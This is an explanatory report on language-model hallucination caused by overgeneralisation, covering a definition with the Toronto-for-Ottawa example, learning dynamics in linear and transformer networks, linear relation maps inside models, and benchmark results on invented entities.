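# Hallucination as overgeneralisation: how language models apply a learned relation where it does not hold

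## What an overgeneralisation error is

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When people ask it factual questions, some of its answers are false but read like any other statement of fact, which researchers call hallucination. Hallucinations have different causes. One is overgeneralisation, in which the model learns a regularity from its training text, such as how cities go with countries or surnames with nationalities, and gives a false answer by applying it to a case where it does not hold. The answer is usually of the right kind (a country, if the question asked for a country) and often shows no sign of doubt.

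Most published classifications sort hallucinations by what they contradict. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text and with established facts about the world. Overgeneralisation errors mostly belong in the last group, which also includes statements that nobody can verify. The survey's example of a factual conflict is a model's answer that the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, was Queen Urraca of Castile. Urraca was his wife; his mother was Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. The answer alone does not show whether the model mixed up two relations of the same man, applied some pattern about royal mothers, or repeated a mistake from a web page. Overgeneralisation is a claim about the cause of an error, which a classification by what the answer contradicts does not identify.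 Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) does list causes, and "generalization to unseen cases" is one of many.

### How a model stores and states a fact

Take the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Researchers often write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Canada, has as its capital, Ottawa). A language model has no table of triples inside it. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and from the tokens so far it computes a raw score for every token that could come next. This score is the logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities:

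p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that after "The capital of Canada is" only three continuations were possible, with a logit of 4 for Toronto, 3 for Montreal and 2 for Ottawa. The probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a model that always takes the likeliest token answers "Toronto". (The numbers are invented. A large current model would put Ottawa far ahead.)

The model turns text into logits through many layers of computation. At each layer, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, called the hidden state. The hidden state at the word "Canada" carries information about the country, and later layers use it to raise or lower the logits of Ottawa and Toronto.

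Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The model can learn a new fact about Canada at either stage.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's hidden states. A probe trained on hidden states from many questions about capitals, each labelled by whether the model answered correctly, might learn to flag the question about Canada before the model starts to answer. The usual measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random error a higher risk score than a random correct answer. If the error gets the higher score in 80 of 100 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

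### The definition

A false answer is an overgeneralisation error if three conditions hold:

1. The model has learned a regularity.
2. The regularity holds for many other cases.
3. The regularity produces this false answer.

In the example, the regularity could be that a country's largest city is its capital. This holds for France, Japan, Egypt and Peru, but not for Canada, where it would wrongly give Toronto as the capital.

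The causal condition is the hardest to establish. Toronto probably appears more often than Ottawa in text about Canada, which could raise its logit even if the model has no rule about capitals. An experimenter can test for the rule by describing an invented country with two cities, asking for the capital, and then swapping the cities' sizes. If the model names the larger city both times, it has the rule. Finding out whether the rule also produced "Toronto" requires an intervention on the model itself or its training data, like those made in experiments on cities and countries. Without one, a model that keeps naming the largest city across many exceptions, such as Australia, Turkey and Brazil, gives much stronger evidence than a single wrong answer that fits the rule, though the evidence is still indirect.

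The model could also answer "Toronto" for other reasons. It might be guessing with no learned basis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. The model has learned what a date looks like, but there is no rule it could use to work out one person's birthday.

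The model might instead be repeating a falsehood. People do write that Toronto is the capital of Canada, and Kalai and colleagues note that models can replicate errors in their training data. Removing false sentences from the data would help prevent copied errors, but it would do little against overgeneralisation, which can arise from text in which every sentence is true, such as the sentences about Paris, Tokyo and Cairo.

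Failed recall is harder to distinguish from overgeneralisation. In failed recall, the model has stored the right answer and gives it when the question is worded differently, but not for this wording. This explains why the model doesn't answer "Ottawa", but not why it gives the answer it does. The error is also an overgeneralisation if the model applies the largest-city rule instead, but not if it names an arbitrary city.

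### Hard cases

A model might give Milan as the birthplace of Elena Moretti, a hypothetical chemist born in Toronto. The link between surname and birthplace is a spurious correlation, a statistical association that does not settle the fact in question. It still counts as a regularity under the definition above if most people called Moretti in the training text come from Italy and the model's answer changes when only the surname does. Replacing "Moretti" with "Tanaka", for example, would have to change the answer to a Japanese city. The word "many" makes the definition imprecise, because there is no natural threshold between a correlation that holds nine times in ten, which is clearly a regularity, and one that holds one time in ten, which is not. A study that uses the term should therefore report how often its regularity holds.

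The surname case is also close to what Zhang and colleagues call bias, which they treat separately from hallucination. Their example of bias is a model that describes the typical elementary school teacher as a woman. The mechanism may well be the same, but "Elena Moretti comes from Milan" is a claim about one person, which anyone with her birth certificate can check. Research on detection makes a related distinction between associated hallucinations, which depend strongly on what the model has learned about the subject, and unassociated ones, which do not.

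A model with no stored fact about Japan's capital could apply the largest-city rule and answer "Tokyo". Because the answer is correct, it is not an overgeneralisation error, even though the same computation gives "Toronto" for Canada. Error counts therefore understate how much a model relies on the rule. A model using only this rule would get full marks on a test covering France, Japan, Egypt and Peru, but would score zero if the test covered only countries whose capital is not their largest city.

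The last case is a reasonable induction that reaches a false conclusion. Someone who knew only that Toronto is Canada's largest city, and that largest cities are mostly capitals, would be right to bet on Toronto as the capital. The conclusion still counts as an error, because the definition concerns truth and cause, not blame. "The capital is Toronto" is a hallucination, but "Probably Toronto, since the largest city is usually the capital" is not, because it gives the evidence along with the conclusion. The same kind of inference makes a model useful on cases missing from its training text, so a developer who stopped the model from using the regularity at all would lose correct answers along with false ones.

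### Confabulation and semantic illusion

Whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies what it has is a distinction that researchers care about. In a survey of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, 19 picked it as one of the dimensions that matter most for sorting hallucinations. The survey comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, who in October 2026 proposed a behavioural test for it. They take hallucination to mean confident incorrectness, so that "I don't know" falls outside, and they sort the questions a model gets wrong by asking each one again in other ways that mean the same and add no hints:

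- If any version brings out the correct answer, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If no version does and the model never expresses uncertainty, it is a confabulation.
- If no version does but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty, which is not a hallucination.

The first name comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they readily say "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

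Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, with trivia and other short factual questions. They varied the wording (up to 30 paraphrases), the instruction and how the model picks its tokens. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. Without that instruction, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, compared with about 4% of the confabulations.

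The labels depend on how many paraphrases are tried. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that prompting cannot reach. Some semantic illusions may also be mislabelled, because a model can guess the correct answer without knowing it. In the median semantic illusion, only 13% of the paraphrases (Llama) or 17% (Gemma) brought out the correct answer, which is four or five in thirty. Lucky guesses could produce that rate when there are few plausible answers. A model that picked at random among ten candidates, independently each time, would pick the right one at least once in thirty attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases do not give the answer away, but that does not rule out lucky guesses.

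Overgeneralisation errors can fall into more than one of these categories. If the model never learned about Ottawa, the largest-city rule can produce Toronto under every wording, and the error is a confabulation. If the model did learn about Ottawa but follows the rule under only some wordings, the same answer is a semantic illusion. If the model says "I don't know" once when the instruction permits it, and never answers Ottawa, the question no longer counts as a hallucination. Learned regularities might be common among the 4% of confabulations that remain when the model is allowed to abstain, since a rule that is nearly always right gives little reason for doubt. This is only a conjecture, because the test sorts errors by whether the right answer can be recovered, not by what produced the wrong one.

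### Why a model answers at all

A model that lacks the fact about Ottawa could simply say so. Kalai and colleagues argue that both stages of training push against this.

Their account of pretraining starts from a simpler task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. Any language model can do this sorting, because one can call a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove a lower bound on the model's own rate of errors when it generates text:

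err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the error rate in the sorting task, |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid outputs to possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. So where true statements are hard to tell from false ones, a pretrained model will generate false ones. The result for arbitrary facts is more concrete. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

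Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better choice whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The average score for answering becomes p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, and the model that gave Toronto a probability of 0.67 would score higher on average by abstaining.

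This explains why the model answers at all, but not why it answers "Toronto" rather than "Montreal". The analysis of arbitrary facts can't explain that choice, because it treats the right answer as a random draw, with no pattern favouring one wrong answer over another. The argument comes closest to describing overgeneralisation when it discusses models that are too simple for their task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is therefore wrong at least half the time.

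Confidence targets would also leave many overgeneralisation errors in place. Suppose the largest-city rule held for nine countries in ten, and a model always gave the largest city a 0.9 probability of being the capital. The model would be perfectly calibrated across all countries, but its confidence would exceed a target of 0.75 for each one, so it would answer every time and be wrong on every exception.

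Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from a firm that compares commercial models, reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The share of all questions answered incorrectly is lower than the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54, read as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. A model with a high hallucination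 rate can also know a lot, since GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the same test for the share of questions answered correctly. The rate counts all incorrect answers together, whether they came from an arbitrary guess, a copied falsehood or a rule that failed, so it does not show how many are overgeneralisations.

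## How networks overgeneralise while they learn

Neural networks were making this kind of error long before large language models existed. In 1981 Geoffrey Hinton described a small network that could apply what it had learned about one thing to similar things. David Rumelhart simplified the design in the late 1980s, and Rogers and McClelland used his version in *Semantic Cognition* (2003) to model how people acquire and lose knowledge about living things.

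Their basic network covers eight plants and animals. Its input is an item and a relation, such as "pine" and "has", and its output is a score between 0 and 1 for every possible completion, such as "roots", "leaves" or "wings". After each example, a learning procedure compares the scores with the correct ones (1 for true, 0 for false) and slightly adjusts the network's connections. Botanists count needles as leaves, but the data follow everyday speech, so a pine has no leaves. The score for "pine has leaves" rises during training before it falls, although no example shows a pine with leaves.

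The network overgeneralises because it learns broad distinctions before fine ones. It separates plants from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual species last. Having leaves goes along with the other properties that distinguish plants from animals. While the network still represents the pine almost like any other plant, learning that other plants have leaves also raises the score it gives to the pine having leaves. Rogers and McClelland call this an illusory correlation.

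### Why strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, explained such errors with a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers of connections and only multiplies and adds. Given an input x that identifies an item, it predicts the item's properties as ŷ = W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are the matrices of connection weights. Training starts from small random weights and changes them in small steps, so the course of learning depends on the whole table of items and properties rather than the latest example.

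Take an invented table with three trees:

| | Oak | Maple | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|
| has roots | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has leaves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| has needles | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits any such table into a sum of patterns:

table = Σ_α s_α u^α (v^α)ᵀ

Each pattern α has a strength s_α (its singular value), a list u^α with a weight for every property, and a list v^α with a weight for every item. This table has two patterns. The first, with strength 2.18, is roughly "trees have roots and leaves", and all three trees have positive weights in it. The second, with strength 1.13, sets the pine apart from the other two trees by adding needles and taking away leaves.

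A pattern's contribution to one cell of the table is its strength times the property's weight times the item's weight. For "pine has leaves", the first pattern contributes 2.18 × 0.58 × 0.46 = 0.58, and the second contributes 1.13 × (−0.58) × 0.89 = −0.58. These contributions sum to the correct value, zero, only once the network has learned both patterns in full.

Saxe and colleagues showed that during training the network contains the same patterns at reduced strengths. Each strength a(t) grows from a small starting value a₀ towards s:

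a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The constant τ sets the time scale. The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start, a fast rise and a levelling off. To come within a small distance ε of its final strength, a pattern needs a time of about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε), so one that is half as strong takes roughly twice as long. With a₀ = 0.01, the example runs as follows:

| Time (in units of τ) | First pattern learned | Second pattern learned | Prediction for "pine has leaves" |
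|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 26% | 8% | 0.11 |
| 1.7 | 88% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 2.5 | 100% | 71% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

The prediction is worst at about 1.7, when the network has learned most of what trees have in common but little of what makes the pine different. Over the same stretch, the squared error summed over all nine cells drops from 5.9 to 0.7, even though the prediction for this one cell gets worse.

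Strong patterns get ahead early because the network has two layers. The learning rule multiplies each layer's update by the weights of the other layer, so a pattern grows in proportion to how much of it the network has already learned. If a is the amount learned, s is the pattern's strength in the data and τ is a time constant, then τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a). While a is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, so even a modest difference in s leads to a large difference in a.

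A shallow network, with a single layer of weights, has no such feedback. Its patterns follow τ·db/dt = s − b, so each covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time. When the first pattern is 60% complete, so is the second, and the contributions of +0.58 and −0.58 cancel throughout training, apart from a small effect of the starting weights. Saxe and colleagues proved that shallow networks never show illusory correlations in this setting. A shallow linear network can represent the same tables as a deep one, so the temporary error comes from how the deep network learns, not from what it can represent.

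In their own example, two broad patterns raise the prediction that a salmon can fly, and a weaker one, which separates birds from fish, later cancels that effect. They also showed that in data with a family-tree structure, broader distinctions have larger singular values, which explains the order that Rogers and McClelland observed. In the example of capitals, "the largest city is the capital" would be a strong pattern, and whatever distinguishes Canada would be a weak one.

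### Networks with nonlinear steps

Practical networks do more than multiply and add, so the exact solution doesn't apply to them. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, Sabatelli (2026) trained a small nonlinear network to reproduce a sine curve, but raised the target by 0.8 on one stretch, which contained about 15% of the training points. Averaged over 20 runs, the network's output on that stretch was about 0.65 above the sine curve early in training. It then fell to 0.43 while the fit elsewhere kept improving, and finally rose towards 0.8. The dip was deeper when these exceptional points were rarer. It was about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the data, and almost nothing at 40%. One of the four curves Sabatelli tried showed practically no dip.

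Sabatelli concludes that the network partly learns the exception, loses it to the rule and then recovers it. The initial learning is doubtful. In the part of the stretch where Sabatelli measured, the sine curve averages about −0.70, so a network that output zero everywhere would already be about 0.70 above it without having learned anything. The curve without a dip happens to be positive there, so a zero output would not have this advantage. Error on the exceptions did fall at first, by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so the network may have learned something about them. It seems safer to conclude that the network is pulled towards the rule and that this pull depends on how rare the exceptions are.

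Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can also learn a broad pattern before its finer restrictions. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained 100 tiny transformers on an artificial language in which words of the classes M, N, P and Q follow one another in that order. Class Q has 40 words in four groups of ten, and the preceding P word determines which group may come next. In one model after 15,000 steps, the 40 likeliest continuations were exactly the 40 Q words, but the model ranked some combinations that never occur in training above others that do. Its mistakes were wrong Q words, never N or P words, and later training narrowed the choice to the right group. These models have a single layer and hidden states of only four numbers, and this small size may itself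 delay the finer distinctions.

### Relation first, subject later

Factual questions have a structure that these experiments lack, because the answer depends on both a subject and a relation. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a simplified transformer can go through a stage in which it uses only the relation. Each of their prompts hides one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant ones, and the model has to produce the matching answer. If there are many more subjects than relations, then at some point in training

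p̂(answer | prompt) ≈ p*(answer | relation)

The left side is the model's prediction, and the right side is how often each answer occurs with that relation, over all subjects. If asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage names the capital of a random country. This is probably because each relation appears in more prompts than each subject does. With S subjects and R relations, all equally common, a given relation appears in one prompt out of R and a given subject in only one out of S, so training strengthens the weights for relations first.

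Nichani and colleagues then trained such a model on 16 subjects and 4 relations with 8 possible answers each. They tracked its loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The loss fell to log 8, stayed there for a while, and then went to zero. A loss of log 8 is what a model gets by giving the relation's eight possible answers equal probability. In this setup the theorem requires at least 128 subjects, so the plateau also occurs outside the conditions the proof covers. It also appeared with the standard form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to weight earlier tokens when it computes a prediction.

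The proof assumes that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles, which is not true of real models. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) drops this assumption and analyses training on a finite number of examples. It derives how vocabulary size, prompt length and the dimensions of the network together determine how efficiently the network learns facts.

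Trained models show a similar order within a single answer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured the layer at which each part of a question begins to control the output. Across four model architectures, the relation began to control it in the middle layers and the entity only in the late layers. This is the order of computation in a trained model, so it cannot confirm the order of learning.

Answering from the relation alone is a borderline case of overgeneralisation. It explains why the wrong answer is a capital, but if all capitals are equally common in the data, it doesn't explain why the model would answer Lima rather than Oslo. Overgeneralisation is clearer when some answers are more common than others. If most people in the training text were born in London, a model at this stage would rank London first as everyone's birthplace, so a learned regularity would produce a specific false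 answer for people born elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues drew each subject's answers at random, so their task contains no regularities that are more specific than "any capital" but more general than "the capital of France". Regularities at that intermediate level cause the problem in the pine example.

### The plateau, and what comes after it

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the process in a more ordinary transformer, with 8 layers and 44 million parameters. They trained it on invented biographies, usually of 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. They drew the attributes independently of the names and tested the model on each person using sentence forms it had not seen for that person.

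The model first learned how common each city or employer is. Its loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach using only these frequencies, with no information about any individual. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, and it was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

The model's attention patterns (the weights it gives to earlier tokens) were still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved these patterns at various points in training and made a new model use them from the start. The new model had no plateau when given patterns from after the plateau, but with patterns from very early in training it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained network. In that early phase, the model attends mostly to the words that show which attribute is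 coming and little to the name. This is enough to learn the frequencies, but learning the relation first in this way slows down learning about individuals.

The team also tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, it predicted their attributes as well as any model could, by matching its probabilities to the overall frequencies. Once it began to learn about the people in its data, its loss on the unseen people rose above that level because it gave them specific wrong attributes with too much confidence. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, and a detector could use that difference.

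Nichani and colleagues use "hallucination" for the plausible wrong answers a model gives during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues count only predictions more confident than the frequencies justify, so for them it starts after the plateau. Under their definition, more training makes hallucination worse, at least for people who don't appear in the training data.

These later errors may not be overgeneralisations in the strict sense. Names and attributes are unrelated in the data, so no rule about names holds for many other people. A stranger's name might still activate what the model has stored about people with similar names. Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people in the training data influence the answer.

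### Why some errors remain

In Saxe and colleagues' mathematical analysis, every illusory correlation eventually disappears, and Nichani and colleagues proved that the loss of their simplified model goes to zero. But deployed models still make errors that fit a learned pattern.

Training may stop before a network has learned weak patterns. With ε at 0.001, the formula for learning time gives about 3.8 units of time for a pattern of strength 2 and about 150 for one of strength 0.02. Zucchet and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model on information about 128,000 people, of whom 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. The model answered correctly about the frequent group but only about half the time about the others. Further training on the rarer people raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%, so too little training was at least part of the cause.

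A model may also lack room. Nichani and colleagues proved a lower bound for a model that stores B bits about facts with M possible answers each, where p(x) is the frequency of the x-th most common fact:

expected loss ≥ log M · Σ p(x), summed over all x ≥ B/log M

With 1,024 possible answers, each fact takes 10 bits, so a million bits hold about 100,000 facts. The model does best by storing the most common facts and missing the rest. The theorem assumes that the facts are unrelated, so it doesn't predict what the model answers when it hasn't stored one. A general rule takes up little space and covers many cases, so the model could plausibly use one instead, but the proof doesn't show this.

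The training data also differ. The tree table includes the fact that the pine has no leaves, and training repeatedly corrects the network's prediction for that cell. Ordinary text rarely lists what is false. A language model has to infer that pines have no leaves from sentences about needles, and it gets no correction about subjects that its training text never mentions.

None of this accounts for errors about facts that the model does know. Some of the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues found are probably of this kind. In these cases the model has stored the fact but gives it only under certain wordings, so neither short training nor limited capacity can explain the error. A model may also learn a fact in stages. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the ability to recall a fact and the ability to recognise it emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model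 families and sizes. The theory of Saxe and colleagues gives one prediction for each pair of item and property, whatever the wording, so it cannot represent a model that has learned the exception and still sometimes answers with the rule.

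## Relations stored as linear maps, and answers for unknown entities

A regularity can only produce a wrong answer if the model stores it in a form that applies to new cases. One candidate is a linear map, such as a single matrix that turns the vector for any country into the vector for its capital. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) used this approach in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, representing each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. To answer a question, their program multiplied the concept's vector by the relation's matrix and picked the concept whose vector was closest to the result.

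Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest example is arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9 that wraps round after 9. The digits can be placed 36 degrees apart around a circle, so that "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. This rotation takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. The program found an equivalent arrangement from 70 of the 90 possible sums, then completed the other 20 correctly. The method was meant to infer unseen facts. *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2001) gives the example of inferring that Giovanni is Alberto's uncle from the facts that Alberto's father is Pietro and Pietro's brother is Giovanni.

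The same procedure gives an answer even for a vector that stands for no digit. For example, the rotation takes a vector at 150 degrees to 258 degrees, where the closest digit is again 7. Paccanaro and Hinton's program had vectors only for the concepts in its data, so this could not happen with an unknown name. A language model, however, computes a hidden state for any string, including a newly invented name.

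### Linear maps inside language models

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such maps in existing models, mainly GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. These maps run from a subject to its answer, unlike the linear links between the answers to two different prompts. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token, taken from an early or middle layer, and let F(s) be the final hidden state, from which the model computes its logits. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. For one relation at a time, Hernandez and colleagues replaced all of them with

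F(s) ≈ βWs + b

They did not train W. For any one subject it is possible to calculate the Jacobian of F, a table of slopes that gives the change in each number of F(s) for a small change in each number of s. They calculated the Jacobian J_i for eight example subjects and averaged:

W = mean of J_i

b = mean of [F(s_i) − J_i s_i]

The averaged slopes turned out to be too shallow, so they multiplied W by a constant β, which they set to 2.25 for GPT-J.

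Their main measure is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. They scored only facts that the model gets right, and only the first token of each answer. Nearly half of their 47 relations reached 60%. The factual relations varied widely:

| Relation | Distinct answers in the dataset | Faithfulness (GPT-J) |
|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 |
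| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 0.41 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 0.36 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 |

GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried agreed with it on more than 6% of them. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. Linear methods did much better on grammar. They reached 0.98 on comparatives of adjectives, and Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, got 90% on relations between word forms using Ws without b. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used a different test on two models and also found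 linearity in several cases, with only a slight effect from rewording the question.

A map can match a model's answers without capturing anything the model uses. Hernandez and colleagues tested for this by inverting the maps. They calculated what change to the hidden state for Miles Davis should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", and when they made that change, GPT-J continued with "guitar". Such edits worked 81% of the time on average across relations, but only 31% of the time for chief executives. For real subjects and relations that the maps fit well, this is good evidence that the model uses the information the map extracts.

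The maps can also recover facts that a model encodes but does not state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that made a false statement twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then had it complete the sentence again. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. Applying the map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject put the true answer first 54% of the time.

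### Why a map answers for any name

In the formula, only the subject term, Ws, depends on the subject, and b is constant. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, separated the two parts in OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data. They took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and built one map for capitals and another for largest cities. The capital map gave the correct capital for 12 countries, and still did so for 12 when its subject term was replaced with the one from the largest-city map. The constant alone gave none. Putting the capital map's subject term into the largest-city map reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. So the constant largely determines whether the map gives capitals or largest cities, and the subject term determines which particular city it gives.

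To choose these countries, they asked the model for the capital and the largest city of 31 countries where the two differ. It got both right for 22, including Canada, and gave the same city twice for the other nine. In eight of those nine, it wrongly named the capital as the largest city. For the ninth, Burundi, it named the largest city as the capital, but that answer may just be out of date, since Burundi moved its capital from Bujumbura to Gitega in 2019. If this model has a rule connecting the two relations, it seems to infer the largest city from the capital, rather than the reverse.

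For athletes, who play one of a few sports, the constant alone gave the right sport for 6 of 24. So a map could produce "soccer" for a person who does not exist. The subject term is also unlikely to be empty for an unknown name, because the hidden state picks up the name's familiar parts. When Rohweder and colleagues read out what the model associates with rho01 Cnc, a star in the constellation Cancer, they got "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", which relate to computer-controlled machine tools.

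Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Maps often worked on relations with the same kind of answer. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were interchangeable, with scores around 0.65. Those scores are modest, because always giving the more common of two possible answers is right at least half the time. But the pattern recurred for countries and antonyms, and in three models. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country", more than specific relations. A map that extracts "country" would presumably return some country for a landmark, a dish or a made-up name.

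### Invented entities

Zucchet and colleagues' small model confidently gave wrong attributes for people it had never seen. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked which relations lead full-sized models to do this. They expected more false answers for linear relations, because a linear map makes it easy to produce a plausible object. For a nonlinear relation, the model would depend more on information about the particular subject, and might more easily detect when that information was missing.

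Their benchmark, SyntHal, has 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. It asks for:

- a company's chief executive and headquarters
- a landmark's country and continent
- a person's father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport, playing position and university
- a product's maker
- a star's constellation
- a superhero's archnemesis and secret identity

They built the names from lists of word parts and searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for accidental matches. The search flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes such as Captain Lake.

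The team told four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer each question with a single short phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply as a refusal or a hallucination, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 replies the team checked. Hedged guesses counted as hallucinations, which is stricter than the definition in this report.

Lu and colleagues measured linearity separately, on real facts from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. They took the subject's vector s from a middle layer and the vector o of the correct answer from a late one. On three quarters of the facts for each relation, they fitted a map by ridge regression, which means choosing W and b to minimise

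Σ ‖o_i − (Ws_i + b)‖² + λ‖W‖², with λ = 1

The second term penalises large weights. Some such penalty is useful because every relation had fewer training facts than the vectors have dimensions, so many different maps would fit the training facts perfectly. They then scored the map on the remaining quarter:

Δcos = mean of [cos(Ws + b, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If a subject's vector has a cosine of 0.05 with the answer's vector, and the map raises this to 0.97, the improvement is 0.92. In the paper's examples, the improvement is 0.62 for chief executives, 0.69 for fathers, 0.92 for constellations and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks.

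For each model, they correlated Δcos with the share of invented subjects that got an answer instead of a refusal, and later repeated the test on three more models:

| Model | Invented subjects answered | Correlation with Δcos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 63.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0% | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.1% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 66.5% | 0.81 |
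| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 64.1% | 0.90 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 67.9% | 0.58 |

All seven correlations are statistically significant, but each is based on only 15 points, one per relation. For Gemma, resampling the relations gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.95 for the correlation. Leaving out any one relation keeps the correlation at 0.52 or higher in all four main models, so no single relation accounts for the result. The 123-billion-parameter model was no better at refusing than most of the small ones, but it dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

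Two of the wrong answers show the contrast Lu and colleagues draw. Asked what country Tedoso Hall is in, a model answered "United States". Asked for the chief executive of Dalete Systems, a model answered "Golan Vekstein". The first answer comes from a short list that the model has learned well, whereas the second required making up a person.

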